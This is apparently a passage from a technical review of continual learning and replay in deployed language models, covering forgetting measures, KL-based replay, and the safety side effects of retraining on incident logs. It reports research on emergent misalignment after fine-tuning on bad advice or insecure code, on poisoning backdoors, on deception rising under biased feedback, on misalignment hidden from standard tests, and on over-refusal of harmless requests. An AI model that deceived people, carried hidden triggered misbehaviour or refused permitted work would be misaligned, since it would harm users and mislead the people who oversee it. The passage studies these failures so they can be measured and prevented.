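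On this account, training on bad advice strengthens the features of a character who would give it, because stronger features make that advice more likely. The same character would also recommend crime, so the model becomes more likely to recommend it too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening just one of these features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%.

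Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is more local than this. They collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's representation of each prompt was from the average of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and how harmful the answers were after fine-tuning averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to produce more harmful answers.

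Telling the original model to act evil did not produce the same pattern as fine-tuning. The average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models in the same test. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on an evil character, but it isn't strong evidence on its own because the four models behind the −0.08 average ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. Better evidence against a single shared character comes from Li and colleagues, who tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice. They found the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed that direction from the medical-advice model, whose misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

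Both explanations may be partly right, since distance predicts which prompts will produce harmful answers and persona features help explain what those answers are like. Distance is more useful to an operator because it shows which prompts to test before an update. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal response to a prompt before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

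When Li and colleagues changed only the format of the content, rewriting advice as code or code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. A log of chat conversations may therefore affect a chatbot's general behaviour more than a log of program output with the same faults.

### How much bad data it takes

In most of these experiments, every training example was bad, whereas a deployment log is mostly ordinary traffic. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed good and bad answers in training sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. With 5% bad answers, the model scored zero on the misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature had already become more active.

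Replay can raise the share of wrong answers in training towards 25%, even though their share of a normal log is probably far below that. If wrong health answers made up 3.2% of the stored records and training drew each one ten times as often as any other record, they would make up about 25% of the draws. Wang and colleagues used 1,500 different wrong answers at the 25% share, so this calculation doesn't show that repeating a smaller number would have the same effect.

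Misalignment can appear after a model has learned most of a task, which is another reason for caution about repetition. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training on insecure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a very large open model, the model stayed aligned until step 8 of 40, by which time it had learned 93% of the task. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save checkpoints, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

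Replaying an incident dozens of times keeps training the model after it has learned most of the lesson, which is when misalignment appeared in those runs. But each run went through its data only once, so the experiment did not test repetition. Early stopping also has limits, because with medical advice, misalignment appeared after 39% of the training progress on average, and no model could avoid it while keeping 90% of the task performance. Deployment incidents that harm people are probably closer to the medical case than to the coding one.

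A large dataset may protect a model from a few unusual examples less than their small share of the data suggests. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks that plant documents in training data, using models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed for an attack to succeed stayed roughly constant, although they made up a far smaller share of the largest dataset than of the smallest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning.

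These attacks create backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear when a prompt contains a particular cue, so they aren't evidence that a few accidental incidents will change a model's general behaviour. But they show that a low base rate is a poor defence against someone deliberately writing to the log.

Biased feedback is closer to ordinary use. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on interactions in which 10% of the users were biased, and its deception rate rose from 26.9% to 30.5%. The increase is small, but an operator that retrained every night could add to it each time.

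### Repairing the model with good examples

The first results suggested that historical replay could reverse these changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure programs, then trained it further on correct code. About 120 correct examples were enough to reduce its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%.

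Later work gives reason to doubt such quick repairs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to restore alignment almost at once. But after the researchers controlled for response length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Some of the apparent recovery may have been a change of style, much as some of the damage in Bach and colleagues' experiment came with short answers.

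More seriously, the harmful behaviour may persist in situations the tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models whose bad training data had been diluted with good data, and models later trained on helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both could look safe in standard tests, but they showed the same broad misalignment as untreated models when a prompt contained certain contextual cues. If a company mixes ordinary conversations into its incident training data, its test scores could therefore recover while the misalignment remains.

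The choice of test affects the result even without such cues. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, although discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the Δ scale. An operator should therefore test several behaviours separately and include prompts that resemble the incidents in subject and format.

### Too many refusals after training on attacks

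Training a model to imitate the bad answers in an incident log risks spreading the fault to its other answers, so operators usually penalise the bad answers or replace them with refusals. If they repeat this training too often, the model can start refusing harmless requests that resemble the attacks in the log, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

*Rapid Response* (2024) comes close to measuring this. It studies how to block new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, after seeing only a few examples of each. The system generates many variations on the observed attacks, which is another way to amplify rare events, then fine-tunes a separate guard model that screens requests. This substantially reduced the success of both familiar and new attacks, with a "modest increase" in refusals of harmless requests. When attacks are rare, even a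 modest increase can mean many harmless requests are refused, as with false fraud alarms.

None of the studies discussed here replayed incidents from a deployed model at different rates and measured the effect on its other behaviour. *Rapid Response* used a benchmark of known attacks. The CLaaS experiment did learn from attacks as they arrived, but it did not test harmless requests. An experiment to measure this effect would keep the number of updates fixed, vary how often training replayed the incidents, and compare the resulting models on attacks, harmless requests that resemble attacks, and unrelated questions.

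The wording of the safety examples also affects how far refusals spread. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the typical refusal into a statement that the model won't help and an explanation of why, and identifies the statement as a driver of false refusals. Training models on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the models less safe. This fits the idea that gradients from different examples add up where the examples agree. Hundreds of incidents may have different explanations but the same opening apology, so training strengthens the apology most.

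*Think Before Refusal* (2025) instead fine-tuned models to reflect on whether a request was safe before answering. These models complied with more harmless requests that looked dangerous than models without that step, and were about as safe on harmful ones. A payments company could apply either method to its chatbot's incident log, for example by storing each attack with an explanation of what made it fraudulent rather than with a stock refusal.

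## Why old skills are lost and which replay protects them

The formula for a training step's side effects on other answers also shows how old skills are lost. Let g_new and g_old be the gradients of the loss on new and old data. If training takes a small step of size η on the new data alone, the old loss changes by about

−η (g_new · g_old),

where the dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A negative dot product means that the old loss rises. Researchers call this interference, and many such steps together can produce catastrophic forgetting.

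### Interference in a model with two weights

Suppose a fraud model adds w₁ to a payment's score if the payment comes from abroad and w₂ if the account is new. It starts with w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.3. An old kind of fraud used foreign payments from new accounts. These should score 1, and the model gives them 0.9. This week's traffic contains only foreign payments from long-standing customers, all legitimate. These should score 0, but the model gives them 0.6.

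With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for each weight is the error if the payment has that feature and zero if it doesn't:

g_old = (−0.1, −0.1) and g_new = (0.6, 0).

The dot product is −0.06. A step of size 0.1 on the new data lowers w₁ to 0.54, so the old fraud's score falls to 0.84 and its loss rises from 0.005 to 0.0128. The formula predicts a rise of 0.006, less than the actual 0.0078, because it ignores the curvature of the loss. Curvature matters most when the model already gets the old case exactly right. If w₂ had started at 0.4, the old gradient would have been zero and the formula would have predicted no rise, but the same step would still have lowered the old fraud's score from 1 to 0.94.

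Replaying this week's payments makes the problem worse. Each pass multiplies w₁ by 0.9, while w₂ stays the same because no recent payment comes from a new account. After 11 passes, the old fraud's score is 0.49, below the 50% alarm threshold. Yet the weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would handle both cases perfectly. Replaying the old fraud as well would lead training to these weights, because g_old would keep raising w₂ while g_new lowered w₁.

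A buffer of recent events can't protect a skill that recent traffic never uses, whatever the sampling rule. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for a simple model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. If all the training data shows the new behaviour, the loss is lowest when the old behaviour's share is zero, even though the model could represent both. Replay changes this only if it adds old samples to the training data.

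A small amount of old data may be enough to preserve a skill. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an overview, explains that learning something is usually harder than keeping it. *Forget About It* (2025) tested this by replaying mathematics data while a model trained on law. When replay made up 1% of the input tokens, the model scored 2.25 points higher on mathematics and 0.69 points lower on law than with one setting of the paper's own replay-free method. At 10%, it scored 3.51 points higher on mathematics and 1.67 points lower on law.

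But these percentages understate how much the model trained on old material. The law examples had short answers, and only the answers counted towards the loss. Replay at 1% of the input therefore supplied about 11% of the tokens the model learned from, and replay at 10% supplied about 56%. Operators setting a replay rate should count the tokens that enter the loss.

### Replaying what the old model would have said

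The original training data is often too large to replay, or another company owns it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026) replaced it with text the model generates itself. They first trained a two-million-parameter model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). Under ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the model learned the next one.

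In the second version, the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate examples of the earlier ones. Training on these examples alongside the new task eliminated the forgetting, without a store of old data. The total loss was

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay,

where λ sets how much the old behaviour counts.

There are two ways to define the replay loss. Next-token training treats each generated token as the one right answer. The alternative penalises changes in the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

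KL(old ‖ new) = Σ p_old log(p_old / p_new),

where the sum runs over every possible next token. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. If the old model gave two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30% and the new one gives each 50%, it is about 0.08.

On text sampled from the old model, the KL penalty and next-token training push the new model in the same direction on average, but next-token training is noisier. Suppose the old model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the new model still does the same. The KL penalty then changes nothing, while next-token training pushes the first token's score up by 0.3 in 70% of samples and down by 0.7 in the other 30%. These pushes cancel out only over many samples.

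Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million parameters on general educational text, then taught it mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model mathematics but damaged its earlier knowledge. The KL penalty caused the least forgetting, whether it used original or generated text, and next-token replay caused only slightly more. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning, so training fewer weights doesn't necessarily protect old skills.

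In *Stabilizing Language Models Under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) stored a few old prompts, had the previous checkpoint answer them, and trained the new checkpoint to match the previous one's token probabilities. They compared this with next-token replay on the same generated answers. When the model learned two sets of facts in turn, the loss on the older set rose by 0.085 with next-token replay and fell by 0.006 with probability matching.

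Both methods preserve the old model's mistakes along with its skills, and neither can recover what the old model had already forgotten. Randomly generated text also seldom covers rare skills. If one generated text in 10,000 concerns a certain disease, a sample of 5,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none about it. Stored prompts or real examples are safer for important rare skills.

### Spare capacity and the learning rate

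Replay can't create spare capacity in a full model. Marek and colleagues trained two small models on English and then on Spanish, with a KL penalty on English. The model trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter before the Spanish learned it without getting worse at English. For the model trained on 17,000, every gain in Spanish made its English worse. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Developers who want models that are cheap to run may train small ones on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, and these may be the hardest to keep updating.

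Larger models forgot less at the same initial loss, although replay made more difference than size. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning also reduced forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps, and the benefit shrinks at very low rates. Replay made it possible to train at a high rate and finish much faster without much forgetting. Most of these experiments used a single new task and models with 46 million parameters or fewer, so they can't show how much spare capacity a large commercial model has after a year of nightly updates.

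### Historical replay in Jupiter-N

Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes historical replay in a much larger model. Locai Labs started from Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, and trained it for Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. NVIDIA, which made Nemotron, publishes its training data, so the company could combine original examples with new outputs from the unmodified model:

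- 15,000 conversations from Nemotron's original instruction-following data
- 8,200 answers by the unmodified model to chat and instruction-following prompts
- 2,060 longer answers in which it reasons step by step

Together these made up 22% of about 116,000 examples, but only about 10% of the tokens in the datasets, because the terminal transcripts are long. If training cut the transcripts to its sequence length of 2,048 tokens, the replayed share of tokens would have been higher.

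From 226,000 terminal transcripts, Drayson selected the 30,000 where the original model was least sure how to continue after the first steps. The recipe therefore trains on unfamiliar material from the new task and uses replay to protect performance on old ones. Scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh science questions (50) | 54.0 | 72.0 |
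| Welsh general knowledge (400 questions) | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal tasks (55) | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Following several instructions at once | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| School mathematics | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Harmful agent tasks completed (lower is better) | 55.4 | 53.8 |

The model gained new skills with no measured loss of old ones, though some of the gains are based on few questions. The nine-point rise in terminal work represents five more tasks solved. How much replay contributed is also unclear, since Drayson reports no 120-billion-parameter run without it. The company used a low learning rate, a small LoRA adapter and a single pass through the data, any of which could have limited forgetting.

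Trials on a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model come closer to testing this. Without generated replay, its instruction-following score fell from 88.7 to 86.1 and its mathematics score from 85.8 to 81.7. With generated replay of chat and instruction-following prompts, the instruction-following score was 88.2, but the mathematics score was still only 81.1. These results are consistent with replay protecting mainly the skills it exercises, but Drayson warns that other settings also changed between the runs.

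### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from an outside source, whereas in RL the model learns from its own answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on picking up a can with a robot-control model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old skills. RL taught the new tasks with almost no loss on unrelated benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only with a loss of old skills, most sharply in mathematics.

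Of the quantities tested, the best predictor of forgetting under either method was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task. An operator can calculate it without any old data. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the image experiment, which is a reason to doubt weight-based replay schedules such as FOREVER's.

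In the image experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose the original network gives an image of an even digit a 40% chance of being a 4, a 10% chance of being an 8, and a 50% chance of being odd. RL reinforces correct answers in proportion to how often the network already gives them, so the network tends towards 80% for "4" and 20% for "8". The divergence of this result from the original is log 2, or about 0.69. If a supervised dataset instead labels every such image "8", the network must move to 100% for "8", which is just as accurate but has a larger divergence of log 10, or about 2.3.

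Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the fully correct policy closest to the original, as measured by KL(new ‖ old). The best predictor of forgetting was KL(old ‖ new), but in the image experiment KL(new ‖ old) predicted it almost as well, at 93%.

Two further tests support their explanation. The researchers worked out which correct labels would change the image network least, and supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. On the chemistry questions, RL using only the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as RL that also penalised wrong ones, while training on other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from on-policy data and didn't require penalties for mistakes.

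*Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning across several tasks and model families, and also attributes the difference to on-policy data. It also reports that approximately on-policy data, generated at the start of each pass through the training set, can reduce forgetting efficiently. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that several DeepSeek models lost almost none of their instruction-following ability after RL.

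The role of KL divergence is less certain. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL-trained model kept more of its earlier ability than a supervised one, even though its outputs had diverged further from the original model's. The paper attributes this to RL preserving more of the internal components that performed the old task. The two methods also did about equally well when the models had learned only a little of the new task. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers another explanation, based on a simple mathematical model. Imitation also teaches the style of the examples, and fitting that style can disturb old answers even when every example is correct. This fits Bach and colleagues' finding that harmless examples in an unusual format weakened refusals.

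How much operators can gain from this depends on their task. Cursor should benefit because its rapid cycle keeps its data nearly on-policy. CLaaS reuses older responses, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not study that kind of RL. RL also can't reinforce an answer the model never gives, so it would be a poor way to teach Welsh to a model that can't yet write it. Small nightly changes can add up over a year, so a model that stays close to its last checkpoint each night may still end up far from the original. Less forgetting also doesn't make a bad reward safe, as o3-mini's misalignment after RL showed.

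### Replaying what the update has damaged

Prioritised replay samples events by their last recorded error, so it can overlook a skill while the model is losing it. Suppose a checkpoint gives a card-skimming fraud from two years ago a score of 95%, and the buffer records an error of 0.05. After a month of updates, the score falls to 60% and the error rises to 0.40, but prioritised replay still uses 0.05 until it samples the event again. Damage-based replay runs the old and new checkpoints on the same stored inputs and replays the events whose outputs have changed most, so this fraud would rank near the top.

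Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFAR*, apply this idea to robots that learn one task after another. Their robot's model predicts both the next actions and what the cameras will see, so it can generate practice runs of earlier tasks:

1. For each earlier task, the system keeps only the first 16 time steps of 20 demonstrations. That is about 5% of the data in 50 full demonstrations. The model generates the rest of each run.
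2. A second network examines the predicted images and infers which actions would produce the changes in them. The system discards runs whose generated actions disagree too much.
3. The model trains for 500 steps on the new task and on the ten most consistent runs from each earlier task.
4. The system compares the actions chosen before and after this training on the same old inputs. It scores each run by the average of its largest 20% of changes, so that a short but serious change isn't lost in a long run.
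5. Training continues for 300 steps with the ten highest-scoring runs from each earlier task.

The table gives an overall score for learning new tasks and keeping old ones on three sets of simulated tasks.

| Replay | Goals | Objects | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 55.1 | 44.3 |
| Generated runs, no selection | 69.5 | 93.3 | 80.4 |
| With the consistency check only | 87.1 | 94.9 | 84.8 |
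| With damage ranking only | 82.5 | 97.1 | 80.6 |
| With both | 91.0 | 97.8 | 88.6 |
| Ten stored demonstrations per task | 90.7 | 97.5 | 90.8 |

Adding damage ranking to the consistency check raised the score by 3.0 to 3.8 points. Without the check, the ranking hardly helped on the third set. The check matters because only 44% of the unfiltered runs succeeded when the simulator carried out their actions. On a real robot with three tasks, the full method scored 57.8, compared with 50.4 for an earlier generative method and 59.8 for replaying 50 stored demonstrations per task.

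*Replay on Demand* (2026) finds a similar benefit in language models. Mixing a fixed share of old text into further training reduced forgetting overall, but the kinds of text forgotten most without replay were generally still forgotten most. Directing replay towards what the model was forgetting protected those kinds better.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a changed action doesn't always mean the model has forgotten something. This is a serious limitation for a deployed model. If the payments company has just changed its refund policy, the answers that differ most from the old checkpoint's may be the ones it meant to change, and replaying the old answers would undo the update. Someone has to remove outdated examples first. The buffer must also contain examples of the skill at risk, as the failure of MIR with random storage showed in intrusion detection.

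### When replay increases forgetting

Replay can also increase forgetting if its examples come from the wrong source. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Meta hasn't published the original Llama training data, so they replaced it with either text that Llama generated from only a start-of-text marker or training data from a different model, OLMo 3. With a KL penalty, both replacements almost eliminated forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge. But ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token training made the model learn a second new kind of text, whereas the penalty only trained it to keep its predictions the same.

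Li and colleagues found a failure even with the KL penalty. They taught models to solve school math problems (GSM8K), then trained them on summarization and creative writing. They kept 64 math prompts and trained the models to match the previous checkpoint's answers to those prompts. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| Model | After learning mathematics | At the end, no replay | At the end, with replay |
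|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.2 | 30.4 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (archived run) | 75.8 | 8.4 | 74.3 |

Replay worked very well for the largest model, but the middle one lost more of its ability to find solutions with replay than without it. The middle model still put its answers in the required format 89% of the time with replay, compared with 0.3% without it. Li and colleagues don't establish the cause. The 64 prompts, each with a single generated answer, may have been enough to teach the format but too few to preserve the reasoning.

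They also derive a limit on what a few stored prompts can guarantee. If the model's behaviour changes smoothly from one prompt to another, then

average change on old prompts ≤ average change on stored prompts + L × average distance to the nearest stored prompt,

where L is the fastest rate at which the change can vary with distance. Training can reduce the first term to zero by fitting the stored prompts perfectly, but this leaves the second term untouched. At that point the stored prompts no longer push on the weights, and the model can still drift on everything that lies between them. This is how a model overfits a small buffer. Lin and colleagues' results fit this account: with five starting sequences per task, their robot scored 80.5 on the first set of tasks, with 20 it scored 91.0, and with 50 it scored 91.5.

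*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a model can forget old tasks even when it replays all the earlier data. Learning the tasks with the clearest signal first makes forgetting less likely, but a deployed model has to learn from events in the order they happen.

### Losing the ability to learn

A model can keep its old skills and still get worse over time at learning new ones. *Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training* (Rahmati, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this loss of plasticity from catastrophic forgetting. If the payments company's model detected 90% of card-skimming fraud last year and detects 60% now, it has forgotten. If a week of training used to raise detection of a new fraud to 90%, but now raises detection of an equally difficult new fraud only to 70%, the model has lost plasticity.

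Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks can end up learning new ones no better than a shallow network. One cause is that some units stop responding. A common kind of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its input becomes negative for every example, its gradient is also zero and training can't change its weights. Replay can help only if some replayed example still activates the unit. The researchers kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units.

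Heavy replay slows new learning, which can look like a loss of plasticity. With a strong KL penalty on English, Marek and colleagues' small, heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish even after 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot severely. The strong penalty had therefore prevented learning that the small models were still capable of.

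An operator can test for lost plasticity by training both the original checkpoint and the latest one on the same unfamiliar data, with the same settings and no replay. If the latest checkpoint learns clearly more slowly, its plasticity has probably declined, and the operator may have to reset units or return to an older checkpoint. If both learn equally well, less replay or a larger model is more likely to help.

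## Measuring forgetting from one checkpoint to the next

An operator can run every checkpoint on the same test sets to see what the model gained and lost with each update. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed recording the scores in a matrix. The standard measures of forgetting are calculated from this matrix.

### The score matrix

Suppose the payments company's model learns three kinds of fraud in three updates. After each update, the company tests the model on all three kinds, including any it hasn't learned yet. Each score is the percentage of test cases the model gets right.

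| Checkpoint | Gift cards | Card skimming | Account takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 (gift cards) | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| After update 2 (card skimming) | 84 | 82 | 45 |
| After update 3 (account takeover) | 72 | 74 | 85 |

Let R(i, j) be the score of checkpoint i on test set j, and let T be the number of updates. R(j, j) is then the model's score on a kind of fraud just after learning it.

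| Measure | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Final average | mean of R(T, j) over all j | (72 + 74 + 85)/3 = 77 |
| Backward transfer | mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over j < T | (−8 − 8)/2 = −8 |
| Forgetting | mean of the highest earlier R(i, j) minus R(T, j), over j < T | (12 + 8)/2 = 10 |
| Forward average | mean of R(i, j) over all i < j | (50 + 40 + 45)/3 = 45 |

Forgetting and backward transfer compare the final score with different earlier scores. The gift-card score rose from 80 to 84 while the model was learning about card skimming, then fell to 72. Backward transfer compares 72 with 80, the score just after learning, while forgetting compares 72 with the peak of 84. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) introduced the comparison with the peak because backward transfer leaves out every score between the first and the last.

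However, peak scores are sensitive to noise. Suppose the true score never changes but each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of 12 earlier scores will be about 1.6 points too high on average, so the measured forgetting will also average about 1.6 points, even though there was none.

The forward average, which Fallah and colleagues used for CLaaS, measures how well the model handles tasks it hasn't yet trained on, but not whether the updates helped. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer subtracts the score of a network with random weights from the model's score on each task just before it trains on that task. For a pretrained model, the original checkpoint is a better baseline. If that checkpoint scored 48 on card skimming and 41 on account takeover, forward transfer is ((50 − 48) + (45 − 41))/2 = 3 points, so most of the forward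 average of 45 reflects what the model could already do before the updates.

A low final average can come from poor learning or from forgetting, and backward transfer helps to tell them apart:

final average = average score just after learning + (T − 1)/T × backward transfer.

In the example, this is 82.3 − 5.3 = 77. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each set, the final average was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, the final average was 43% and backward transfer was −40 points. The formula implies that the extra passes raised the average score just after learning each set, from about 61% to 81%, but the network then lost far more of what it had learned. A model that forgets nothing can still be inaccurate. Separate small networks, one for each rotation, lost nothing but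 averaged only 56% after one pass.

Accuracy on incoming data can hide forgetting, because most of that data comes from the current task. In a demonstration from CapyMOA's *Online Continual Learning*, a small network with a 200-slot replay buffer correctly classified 90% of digits as they arrived. At the end of training, it scored 83% across all tasks, with a backward transfer of −18 points.

Live traffic has no task boundaries, so an operator needs a row of scores for each checkpoint and another for the original model. The original model's row contains the starting scores for skills the model had at release.

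### Gains and losses that cancel out

A test score can stay the same while the model gets different questions right. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and compared its answers on four unrelated tests before and after this training. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained several models on recent web pages and asked them about older news. The table shows changes as percentages of all questions.

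| Model and test | Newly wrong | Newly right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, four unrelated tests | 3.56 | 3.61 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, true/false news | 8.5 | 8.2 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice news | 3.7 | 4.8 | +1.1 |
| OLMo2-7B, true/false news | 9.3 | 26.0 | +16.7 |

OLMo2 improved a lot overall, but it got more questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly than Llama did, even though Llama got slightly worse overall. Öncel and colleagues attribute the general improvement on older news mainly to the training data. Web crawls revisit many old pages, so training on "new" data also replays old material.

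Cho and colleagues also report retention, the percentage of initially correct answers that remain correct. In one experiment, a smaller Qwen model lost only 2.0 points on average across the four unrelated tests, but its retention was 89.6%. Its score on the worst of the four tests fell by 9.6 points.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue for counting individual answers because gaining one piece of knowledge doesn't make up for losing another. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training method, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Losses were often greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics and logic often improved. Larger models usually forgot less.

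Guessing can also change answers. Two models that answer true/false questions at random will appear to show 25% forgetting, since the first is right and the second wrong on a quarter of the questions. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract

(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after),

where a is accuracy and k is the number of choices. If accuracy on a four-choice test falls from 80% to 70%, and no wrong answer becomes right, raw forgetting is 10%. The formula subtracts 2 points, leaving 8%, although the paper gives about 6% for this example.

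The correction is too small if the model guesses on the same questions both times. Suppose it knows 60% of the answers to a four-choice test and guesses the rest, both before and after an update that changes nothing. It will score 70% each time, and 7.5% of its answers will go from right to wrong by chance (40% × 1/4 × 3/4). The formula subtracts only 3 points, leaving 4.5 points of apparent forgetting. An operator can measure these chance changes directly by running the old checkpoint twice on the same questions and counting how many answers change.

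A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained for coding answered general questions with code, which made the answer hard to extract. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model 20 facts in succession by training on repeated statements. The model then failed every strict question about some of the earlier facts, and 225 of its 327 wrong answers about those facts contained content from a later fact. This suggests that newer facts were interfering with older ones, which may still have been in the weights. Operators should therefore save the answers as well as the scores.

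### Temporary drops during an update

Even a matrix with a row for every released checkpoint doesn't show what happens during training. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested image classifiers after every training step. When a new task began, accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply and then partly recovered, even with replay, a pattern they call the stability gap.

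Replay doesn't prevent the drop because it has almost no effect at first. A model that already fits its stored examples well gets a gradient near zero from them, so the new data determines the first few steps. Replay starts to counteract the new data only after the model's answers on the stored examples have got worse. A penalty on changes in the model's predictions has the same weakness, since the old and new models are identical before the first step.

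The two-weight fraud model from the previous section shows the effect. It starts at w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4, so the old fraud scores 1, and it trains on the old fraud and the new legitimate payments together. With a step size of 0.1 and the two gradients added, the old fraud's score falls to 0.83 over eight steps. It then climbs back towards 1, reaching 0.95 at step 44. Tests run only before training and many steps later would miss this temporary drop.

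De Lange and colleagues measure the gap by taking the model's lowest score on each old task since learning it, then averaging these minimums. In one experiment, a network with a 1,000-image replay buffer learned three sets of digits, each rotated further than the last. Increasing the rotation between sets from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average by 6.6 points, but it lowered the average minimum from 94.3% to 69.2%. The gap therefore grows when new data differs greatly from old data, as it might after a sudden burst of incidents.

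*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) provides some evidence of a similar effect in language models. It describes "collapse, recovery and erosion" of old facts in small transformers (the type of network behind LLMs) and in OLMo 2 1B, a small language model.

Users might encounter the gap if the system puts new weights into service after every few training steps, but they won't if the operator finishes each update and tests the result before release. Early stopping, which prevented misalignment in some of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, could also end training while performance on old skills is down. An operator that stops early should test old skills on the exact checkpoint it plans to release.

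### Why each checkpoint needs a fixed reference

Suppose the company rejects any update that scores more than 1 point below the checkpoint it would replace. If each update lowers the score by 0.2 points, all of them will pass. With one update every five hours, as in Cursor's cycle, the company will make 34 updates in about a week, and the score will fall by 6.8 points. If the company had instead compared each update with the original checkpoint, it would have rejected the sixth one under the same 1-point limit.

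Losses can build up this way in practice. In another experiment in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, 20 updates lowered a model's average benchmark accuracy from 81.0% to 62.3%, an average loss of less than one point per update. If the loss was evenly spread, every update would have stayed within a 1-point limit between neighbouring checkpoints.

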